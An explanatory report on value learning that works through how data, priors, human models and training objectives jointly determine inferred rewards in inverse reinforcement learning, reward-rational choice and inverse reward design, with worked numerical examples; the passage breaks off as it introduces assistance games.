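# Jointly modelling data, prior assumptions and objective functions in value learning

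## What are the data, the prior and the objective in learning someone's values?

In value learning, an area of artificial intelligence research, a machine infers what people want instead of receiving a complete statement of it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the usual set-up. A person's values form a function V that assigns a number to every outcome the person cares about. The person's behaviour reveals part of V. The machine builds its own version, V′, and tries to maximise that.

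The entry *value learning* on the forum LessWrong traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey proposed that an agent should start with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability attached, rather than a single one. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* considers a system that learns what to value from labelled training data. In the most demanding version, described in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, the machine learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour, and the function must be good enough that a capable system maximising it would do better for people than they do for themselves. Unlike a machine that only copies people, one meant to improve on them needs a view about where they go wrong.

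What a machine learns about someone's values depends on its data, its starting assumptions and the objective its designers train it on. Researchers disagree about whether to analyse the three as one specification or separately, partly because they use the terms loosely.

### The components

The data are the evidence about human values that the learner receives, such as choices, demonstrations, comparisons between options, or text. They are rarely enough on their own to identify what someone values. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben taking a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Only a learner with earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably took the can by mistake.

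Behavioural data also don't cover everything a person values. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to show it, and nobody's behaviour has yet shown their attitude to technologies that don't exist yet or catastrophes that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring such values from other values, because people want many things as means to more basic ends. A machine that has learned how much someone cares about their health can then work out how they feel about scorpions. This may well be right, but it is an assumption about how human values are related, and the machine needs it in addition to the data.

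"Objective" has two meanings here. The training objective is the loss or score that the learning process minimises or maximises. The reward function, which decision theorists call a utility function, scores outcomes and is usually what value learning tries to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An engineer might train the learner to make a person's recorded choices as probable as possible. The engineer chooses that training objective, while the inferred reward function is supposed to describe the person. People confuse the two because engineers often go on to train a second system to maximise the inferred reward, so the output of one stage becomes the training objective of the next.

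De Font-Reaulx argues that, strictly speaking, the function inferred by inverse reinforcement learning captures a person's preferences, which already mix basic rewards with beliefs about what leads to what. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she cares about not having the flu, but a learner concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

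The word "prior" causes more trouble, because people use it for three kinds of assumption. In the strict sense, a prior is the set of probabilities that the learner assigns to hypotheses, here reward functions, before it sees the data. Bayes' rule updates these into a posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the data.

The human model is the assumed link from a person's reward function and beliefs to their observed behaviour. In Bayesian terms it is the likelihood, though people often loosely call it part of the prior because it is also an assumption the learner starts with. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as a rule under which people choose higher-reward options more often, especially when the difference in reward is large. The rationality parameter, β, controls how consistent they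 are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity they always take the best option. One reason for the rule's popularity, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution that matches certain constraints from observed behaviour. The paper also discusses alternatives, such as the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people perfectly maximise utilities that fluctuate.

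A proposal can also assume a human model without mentioning one. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggests learning first from what people want for their lives while they are still working out their values. The reply is that this assumes a "mistake model" in which anything people do may be an error, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. That assumption could be false, because people may say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the machine argue with them about their values.

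Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning algorithm to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Two neural networks could give the same results on every comparison in a training set but different results for an outcome the set doesn't cover. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser affect which network training produces. Nobody writes this preference down as probabilities, so it is harder to inspect than a prior in the strict sense, though it can affect what is learned in the same way.

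### A worked example: tea and coffee

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 8 times in 10, and a machine has to infer the utility gap, meaning the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee. The human model is the Boltzmann rule, which for two options reads:

odds of choosing tea = exp(β × utility gap)

The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4. The best-fitting gap is therefore ln 4 / β, so it depends entirely on β.

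| Assumed β | Best-fitting gap | Predicted chance of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 | 80% |

The last row describes a person who tends to choose what they like less. Most work rules this out. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines β as zero or above. That restriction is an assumption made before any choices are observed, and the ten choices provide no evidence for it.

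Suppose the machine has only two hypotheses, the pair (β = 1, gap 1.39) with prior probability 0.7 and the pair (β = −1, gap −1.39) with prior probability 0.3. Under each, the probability of seeing exactly eight teas in ten choices is about 0.30. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both priors by the same number, and the posterior stays at 0.7 and 0.3. The same would be true with 800 teas in 1,000 choices. A theorem on irrational agents extends this difficulty from one pair of drinks to whole patterns of behaviour.

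The gap the machine reports depends on its training objective. If the objective is to minimise expected squared error, the best report is the posterior average, 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 1.39, or 0.55. If the objective is to name the likelier hypothesis, the report is 1.39. Neither hypothesis allows a gap of 0.55, which with β = 1 would predict tea about 64 times in 100. Both reports favour tea, so the difference is harmless if the machine only pours drinks. But if tea costs more and the extra cost is worth one unit of utility, the machine buys tea when it reports 1.39 and coffee when it reports 0.55.

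The survey notes that β is not identifiable (even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it) without a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the rewards are already known. For example, if the machine's designers knew that this person's gap between tea and water was exactly 1, and saw the person choose tea over water 73 times in 100, they could infer that β = 1. They could then work out the coffee gap too, provided the person is equally consistent about both pairs.

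*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, by experiment and by theory, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that inferring β works better than assuming it. Inferring β also helps with several known human biases that the Boltzmann rule does not describe, because a noisy-choice model with a learned β approximates many of them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β vary from one piece of feedback to the next, according to how reliable that feedback is likely to be. According to the survey, though, estimating β still requires information beyond the comparisons themselves.

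### General Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule in its ordinary form needs a full probability model of the data, and for human behaviour nobody has a trustworthy one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the probability model with a loss, a number for how badly a hypothesis θ fits an observation. Their update is:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × total loss(θ))

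The total runs over all the observations, and the positive number w sets how much the data count against the prior.

The derivation treats choosing a posterior as a decision that minimises the sum of two quantities, the expected loss under the candidate distribution and the candidate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Up to a constant, this sum equals the divergence between the candidate and the normalised product of the prior and exp(−loss). That divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two coincide, so the posterior is the normalised product. The derivation uses Kullback–Leibler divergence because updating must be coherent, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same posterior as updating on both at once.

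Setting the loss to the negative logarithm of the likelihood and w to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. In the tea example, each tea then adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss, and each coffee adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The total for ten cups is 5.00, and exp(−5.00) is 0.0067, which is 0.8⁸ × 0.2². This is the likelihood of the ten choices in the order they came, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by it.

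With another loss, someone has to choose w. At w = 0 the data don't change the prior, and at very large w the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that fits best. Suppose the loss counts the choices that go against a hypothesis. "Prefers tea" then has a loss of 2 and "prefers coffee" a loss of 8, so the posterior odds for tea are exp(6w) if the prior odds are even. That gives 1.8 to 1 at w = 0.1 and 403 to 1 at w = 1. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w, such as matching the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals, but decline to recommend one over the others.

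The generalized Bayes formula has been presented as a valid update of beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) accept the formula but interpret it more narrowly. They prove that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they call the output a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among options. Its "prior" is a baseline to stay close to instead of a belief.

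Their test is to add up exp(−w × loss) over every observation that could have occurred and see whether the sum is the same for all hypotheses. The counting loss passes because its sum is 1 + exp(−w) whichever drink the person prefers. It therefore amounts to a human model in which the person slips at a fixed rate, which is 27% if w = 1 and 20% if w = ln 4. A loss that subtracts the gap for each tea and adds it for each coffee fails, because its sum changes with the gap. For the ten cups, the total loss is −6 times the gap, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior centres on a gap of 6w, which is 6 if w = 1 and 0.6 if w = 0.1. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the gap. For value learning, the narrower reading seems right wherever people want to treat "70% likely to prefer tea" as a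 probability, though this is no objection to using the formula to make decisions.

The formula is also used outside statistics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that the ideal result of a common method for training language models on preferences is an update of this kind. The reference model, which training starts from and stays close to, serves as the prior, and the exponential of the scaled reward serves as the likelihood.

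Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, generalise further with what they call the rule of three. The posterior is the distribution q, within an admissible family of distributions, that minimises:

expected total loss under q + divergence of q from the prior

An analyst chooses a loss, a divergence and a family of distributions. Choosing negative log-likelihood, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the family of all distributions gives ordinary Bayes, provided the normalising constant is finite and positive, as *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport* (2026) notes in restating the rule. Without the divergence term, all the probability would go to the best-fitting hypothesis.

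In this form, picking the more probable hypothesis in the tea example is a choice of admissible family, though it earlier looked like a choice of training objective. We can use the ordinary loss and divergence but admit only distributions that put all their probability on a single hypothesis. The two hypotheses have equal losses, so the rule selects the one with the smaller divergence from the prior. The divergences are −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, so it selects β = 1 and a gap of 1.39.

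Knoblauch and colleagues conclude from their rule that a designer should change the loss if the model of the data is wrong, change the divergence if the prior is poor, and shrink the family if computing power is short. They prove the first two as a theorem, with the prior, the family and the sample size held fixed. This is a good argument for considering the parts one at a time when building a learner, but it doesn't cover working backwards from a posterior to the parts that produced it.

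### Moving a term from the loss to the prior

If we multiply the prior by exp(h), where h(θ) is any function of the hypothesis, and add h/w to the total loss, the two changes cancel in the general Bayesian formula and the posterior stays the same. In the tea example, with w = 1, a machine with the 0.7 and 0.3 prior reaches the same probabilities as one with an even prior and a penalty of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, added to the loss of the hypothesis that β = −1. The first machine's designer would say that people with β = −1 are rare, while the second's would say that the training objective discourages that answer.

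The border between prior and data is just as movable. Bissiri and colleagues point out that a prior can take the form of a loss on imagined observations. If β is fixed at 1 and the prior over the gap is equivalent to one imaginary tea and one imaginary coffee, the most probable gap is ln(9/3), or 1.10, instead of 1.39. The posterior is the same whether the designer calls those two cups a prior, adds them to the data, or writes them into the loss as a penalty.

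This exchange between prior and loss holds only for a given set of data, because a prior counts once while a loss on each observation adds up. If the designer put the 0.85 penalty on each of the ten choices, the total would be 8.5, which would nearly rule out β = −1. To match that with a prior, the designer would have to change the prior with each new cup. Watching a learner as its data grow can therefore reveal some of what a single posterior does not show.

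A similar exchange is possible with the other kind of loss, which scores a report or an action against the truth. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) recall the statistician Herman Rubin's 1987 remark that Bayesian decisions depend on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product. *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) explains that, for estimates, a positive weight on some hypotheses can therefore be placed in either the loss or the prior without changing the answer. If the machine has an even prior over the two tea hypotheses, and squared errors are weighted by 7 when β = 1 is true and by 3 when β = −1 is true, it reports 0.55, as before.

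This time the reports agree but the posteriors differ (0.5 and 0.5 against 0.7 and 0.3). An observer who sees only the reported gap cannot tell whether the machine treats contrary people as rare, which is a factual claim, or gives little weight to mistakes about them, which is a value judgement. Robert and Rousseau conclude that analysts should test the robustness of the model, the prior and the loss, not only of their product.

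### Three claims in the word "joint"

In this report, "joint specification" means the data, the prior, the human model and the training objective taken together. The claim that value learning needs "joint" modelling can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Only the combination of data, prior and objective determines what the machine learns. The tea example is enough to show this, because the same ten choices led to gaps of 1.39, 0.69, 0.55 and −1.39 as the prior and objective changed.

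Another, stronger claim is that nobody can judge one part right or wrong while the others remain open. This does not follow from the first claim, but it has some support. We can't predict behaviour from a prior over utility gaps until β sets the scale, since a gap of 1.39 means tea 80% of the time if β = 1 and 94% if β = 2. But a calibration task with known rewards would test β without any prior over the coffee gap, and anyone can check whether the ten cups were really eight teas and two coffees. How far the claim holds probably varies from case to case.

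The last claim, about design, is that engineers should build or learn the parts together. A team could accept both of the other claims and still reject this one. It might estimate β in one study and take its prior from another, in line with the modular approach that Knoblauch and colleagues recommend, or it might have the machine learn facts first and apply preferences afterwards. Conversely, a team that could test β and the reward function separately might still learn them in a single process because that uses the data better.

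## How do models of reward learning combine the three?

Choosing between tea and coffee takes one step, but most behaviour takes many, and each step changes what the person can do next. Researchers usually describe such behaviour with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of reaching each state after an action, and a reward for each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the best policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function.

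### Actions as evidence

Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of an expert whose preferred action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the action, so the paper proposes inferring a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function.

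The data are pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. The human model uses a quantity written Q\*(s, a, R). This is the total reward the expert would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if R were the reward function and later rewards counted for somewhat less. The higher an action's Q\*, the more probable it is:

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q\*(s, a, R))

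posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × exp(β × total Q\* of the observed actions)

The machine infers only R. The designer supplies β and the transition probabilities, and assumes that the expert is pursuing reward instead of exploring. The designer also assumes that the expert's policy stays the same over time, which makes the observations independent given R.

To get the probability of an action, we have to divide exp(β × Q\*) by its sum over all the available actions. The second formula leaves out this sum. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant, but it changes with R. In the tea example, suppose that β = 1 and that the prior is uniform over rewards between −5 and 5 for each drink. Without the sum, the most probable hypothesis gives both drinks a reward of 5, so the utility gap is zero. Including the sum restores the gap of 1.39. Later versions of the model keep the sum, which represents what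 the person could have done instead.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a beta distribution when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. For adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, they use a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure.

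The machine uses the training objective only after computing the posterior. As in the tea example, it reports the posterior mean if the objective is squared error and the median if it is absolute error. If its task is to act well in the expert's place, Ramachandran and Amir prove that it should follow the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This is because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its expected value depends only on their means. A machine that maximises expected reward in that same environment can therefore ignore the rest of the posterior.

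They also prove that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which returns a single reward function, is a special case. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, so a designer who used it would have adopted that prior, perhaps without knowing it.

In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. Both experts were simulated and imperfect. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution although the learner's prior was uniform, so the method tolerated a somewhat wrong prior. In the adventure games, which also involved no people, the prior that linked similar states did significantly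 better than the generic priors.

### Paths as evidence

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each path by its features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

probability of a path = exp(weights · features of the path) / Z(weights)

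Z is the sum of the exponential over all possible paths. The data are the paths that people took, the designer supplies the features and the map, and the machine infers the weights. The model has no separate β because the scale of the weights already determines how consistent people are.

Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which makes some paths more probable than others only as far as matching those averages requires. Fitting the model means finding the single set of reward weights that makes the demonstrated paths most probable. The basic method has no explicit prior, but allowing for sampling error in the averages adds a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to a prior.

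At the best-fitting weights, the model's average features equal those of the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the learner then earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This doesn't show that the learner has found the true weights.

The same data can imply different rewards depending on whether the human model assigns probabilities to actions or to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. In the path model, each route has a probability of one third. In Ramachandran and Amir's action model, the driver first chooses between the separate route and the shared road, which look equally good, and then chooses again at the fork, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose a driver takes each route a third of the time. Under the path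 model, these data imply that the routes are equally good. Under the action model with β = 1, they imply that the separate route is worse than the other two by ln 2 (0.69), because the driver chose it half as often as the shared road.

The two models agree if the shared road's value includes a bonus for the choice it leaves open. We would replace the value of the best continuation, r, with ln(exp(r) + exp(r)), which is about r + 0.69. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that both maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and standard models of route choice in transport research use this "soft" calculation.

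Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves a similar equivalence between the maximum-entropy model and a model that econometricians call dynamic discrete choice. Dynamic discrete choice extends random-utility models to sequences of choices, so it attributes the randomness in people's behaviour to fluctuating utilities. The maximum-entropy model instead gives the person a bonus for acting randomly. If the fluctuations have a particular distribution and scale, the two models predict the same behaviour, and no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Neither model shows whether the randomness is error or real variation in what people want, which matters for a machine meant to improve on their choices.

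Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, they compared how well several models predicted the other 7,403.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
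| Action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Path model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The path model's lead over the action model is small but statistically significant. On a geometric average, the path model also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times the probability that the action model did. This is good evidence about how to predict taxi routes, but Tran and colleagues point out that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. A driver might avoid a road because of a closure that the map doesn't show, and a flexible reward function can wrongly represent the closure as a dislike of that road.

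In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change over time. They start from the known result that infinitely many reward functions produce the same maximum-entropy policy. Even a perfect record of the policy cannot determine which one is correct, so they use a prior to choose. One prior favours the reward function that changes least often, and they prove that a fast algorithm finds it exactly. The other favours reward functions built from few features. They write both priors as losses to minimise over the reward functions that fit the policy, so each prior serves as a training objective.

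### Choices from an implicit set

Actions and paths aren't the only behaviour that carries information about rewards. People also compare options, give instructions, push robots out of the way and switch them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, which may exist only in the designer's model. Because a reward function scores robot behaviour and not, say, sentences, they add a "grounding" that translates each option into behaviour:

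probability of choosing c = exp(β × reward of c's grounding) / sum of the same over all options

When an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their expected reward. As before, multiplying this likelihood by a prior over reward functions gives the posterior. The data are the person's choice, and the designer must supply the options, the grounding, β and the prior.

| What the person does | Assumed options | What each option stands for |
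|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction in the domain | All paths that fit the instruction, equally likely |
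| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | The path the robot took or the one the person expected |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state it could be in | Past human behaviour that ends in that state |

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by maximizing entropy under the single constraint that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. With no shortfall, the reward function must score each chosen option at least as high as every alternative.

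The options a model assumes a person had can change what it infers from the person's choice. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, and a model that includes that instruction among the options can infer that the person probably didn't want this.

Suppose a robot is carrying a tray towards a rug when someone switches it off. One hypothesis is that the person only wants it to keep off the rug, so carrying on has a reward of −2, stopping 0 and going round the rug 1. The other is that the person doesn't want the robot moving about at all, so going round also has a reward of −2. If the person could only switch the robot off or do nothing, then with β = 1 the probability of switching it off is 88% under both hypotheses, and the press is not evidence for either. If the person could also have pushed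 the robot onto a path round the rug, the probability of switching it off is 26% under the first hypothesis and 79% under the second. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the press now makes the second 75% likely.

Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice. In their model, a person first chooses the type and then the particular response. In their simulation, the person could either correct a robot near lava or switch it off. A learner that took account of the unused type learned more about the reward than one that ignored it. But when the simulated person picked the type at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with considerably worse beliefs.

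Putting all feedback in one form lets a machine combine it. If the pieces are independent given the reward function, their likelihoods multiply. In a simulated case study, Jeon and colleagues taught a robot arm to balance efficiency against keeping its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible reward functions. A hand-written reward function that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest caused bad behaviour in two other environments. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right behaviour in all four.

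The machine can also use its posterior to decide which kind of feedback to ask for next. In eight small grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, points out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning could already handle any kind of behaviour, given a model of how the behaviour relates to reward. Reward-rational choice gives a way to build that model. Assistance games, in which a machine learns and acts at the same time, need such a model too. Milli also studies people who give in to temptation, for whom the right options to model may be whole menus. A learner can recover which menu they would have preferred beforehand from their choices between menus, but not from only what they pick from a menu.

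Finding the true set of options remains a problem. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it. Tran and colleagues describe the same difficulty in transport research, where analysts don't know which routes a traveller considered. Generating a list of plausible routes can bias the results unless the analysis corrects for how the list was generated. Ziebart and colleagues limited their taxi model to a class of reasonably good paths, mainly to speed up computation.

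### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the reward function its designer chose as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a definition of it. They call the written function a proxy. The robot uses this proxy as data, although it would normally be the robot's objective.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages grass. The function doesn't cover lava because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the function literally treats lava as harmless and may drive into it.

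The human model assumes that Alice tends to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. As in the path model, rewards are weighted sums of features. Let φ(proxy) be the average feature counts of the paths that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows the proxy. Then, for true weights w:

probability of the proxy ∝ exp(β × w · φ(proxy))

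posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β × w · φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ) over every proxy Alice could have written. The data consist of the proxy she wrote. The robot also needs the training environment, the set of possible proxies, β, a prior over the true weights, and a model of how Alice expects a robot to behave when it follows a proxy.

A small example shows what Z(w) does. Suppose Alice could have written only two proxies. With the first, the robot walks ten steps and avoids grass. With the second, it walks six steps, four of them on grass. Each step has a true reward of −0.5, and the robot has to work out whether grass carries a further penalty of 1 per step or none. Alice writes the first proxy, and β = 1. Her choice is worth −5 under either hypothesis, because the robot never touches grass, so the top line of the formula is the same for both. The proxy she rejected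 makes the difference, because it would have been worth −7 if grass is penalised and −3 if it isn't. Her choice therefore has a probability of 88% if grass is penalised and 12% if it isn't. With an even prior, the robot concludes that grass is probably penalised.

The training environment contains no lava, so neither proxy leads the robot to touch any. The lava weight therefore doesn't affect the likelihood or Z(w), and if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava, which seems right, since Alice's choice contained no information about lava.

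This doesn't yet keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20. Its mean is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross lava to save a few steps, just like a robot that takes the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning to prevent this. The robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. It now treats lava as −20 and goes around it. The safe behaviour depends on the context of the proxy, a prior that includes bad possibilities, and an objective that emphasises those possibilities.

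Z(w) is what makes the posterior hard to compute. The set of possible proxies may be infinite, and finding φ for each one means solving a planning problem. Because Z(w) depends on w, it doesn't cancel when the robot compares two candidates for the true weights. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations:

- They add up over a finite random sample of proxies instead of all of them. Including the candidate weights themselves in the sample helped in practice.
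- They replace the sum over proxies with the maximum-entropy model's sum over paths, raised to the power β. The robot then behaves as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with the average features φ(proxy). This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but the alternatives are now paths the robot could have taken instead of proxies Alice could have written.

Their experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava, comparing a literal robot with robots that used each approximation. There were four versions of the task:

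- In the side-effect version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but never met lava in training.
- In the reward-hacking version, two sensors agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- In the raw-observation version, the robot had no lava feature and saw each cell as 50 noisy numbers. The proxy was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
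- In the classifier version, the proxy instead used the output of a classifier that knew only those three types of terrain.

In the first two versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. The raw-observation results were similar, although the robot had no concept of lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could reason about it.

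The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a simple setting, but it has weaknesses as a test of value learning. The experimenters picked the proxies at random or fixed them in advance instead of having people design them, so they did not test whether designers make the kind of mistakes that the model assumes. Whether the robot enters lava is also a lenient measure, because a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar terrain would do well on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

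The planner worked much better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took it over the whole path, probably because no single sampled set of weights then had to capture the danger of every terrain. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which path looks safest. The average features from training worked best as that reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose these settings by comparing them on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so the results on those versions may look better than they should.

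The prior has to include a reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would probably not represent what Alice wants, and inference could not correct this. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires little of the space of true rewards beyond a prior over it and a way to approximate the posterior. But it still assumes that the set of possible proxies and the robot's response to each are known.

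*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats the proxy as a noisy sign of the true reward, modelling the true reward function as a random variable and the proxy as an approximation of it. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy carries no information about the environment in which the agent acts. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the environment the designer had in mind is essential to interpreting the proxy.

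### Benefits and computing costs

An advantage of these models is that their assumptions are explicit. Someone who doubts the conclusion about the rug can ask whether the person really could have pushed the robot, change the set of options, and see whether the conclusion changes. Tran and colleagues recommend that models of travel separate the environment, what the traveller wants, how the traveller chooses, and how the analyst observes the traveller. All four can affect a single inference, but separating them makes it easier to find the source of an error.

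The models are also only partly joint. Data, prior and human model combine in the posterior, but in Ramachandran and Amir's framework and in inverse reward design, the designer can change the loss or the attitude to risk without recomputing the posterior. This suits modular design, even though the robot's final behaviour depends on all the parts.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because testing how well a reward function explains behaviour usually requires working out how someone would act on it. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior by moving step by step through the space of reward functions. Solving the whole planning problem at each step would be slow, so their algorithm keeps the current best policy and updates it only when it stops being optimal. They prove that with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps grows roughly with the square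 of the number of states. Each step still involves some planning, and the theorem doesn't cover their more informative priors.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still identifies the planning inside each sample as the reason Bayesian methods take so much computation. The paper deals with groups whose members have different rewards. Fitting one reward function to such a group gives an average that may represent nobody. Earlier Bayesian methods could divide people into types, but the designer had to fix the number of types in advance. The new method infers that number along with the rewards, using a prior that always leaves some probability for a new type. The paper checks the implementation against known rewards on a standard simulated benchmark.

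*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The likelihood has no known exact formula in this set-up, so the method must approximate it too. The aim is to make Bayesian inference practical for problems with many more dimensions. This matters because a full posterior can help a machine find policies that are safe under several possible rewards and choose which further data to collect.

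## What changes when the learner's own actions produce its data?

A machine may have to act before it has finished learning, whereas most of the models so far assume that someone collects the data and the machine then infers what they imply. Suppose a drinks machine estimates that someone probably prefers tea, so it pours tea every morning. It observes how the person reacts to tea but never to coffee, so its early estimate has determined which data it gets. The person may also behave differently because the machine is learning from them, for example by leaving a cup of tea they would otherwise have drunk.

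A Bayesian learner can allow for its influence on the data if its human model covers how people respond to the learner's actions. If tea was the only drink on offer, an empty cup is weak evidence that the person prefers tea. But the objective now affects the data too, because a learner with a different objective acts differently and sees different data. It therefore ends up with a different posterior, whereas in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning a designer can change the loss without recomputing the posterior.

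### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It is a two-player Markov decision process whose reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Both players know the prior over θ and the starting state.

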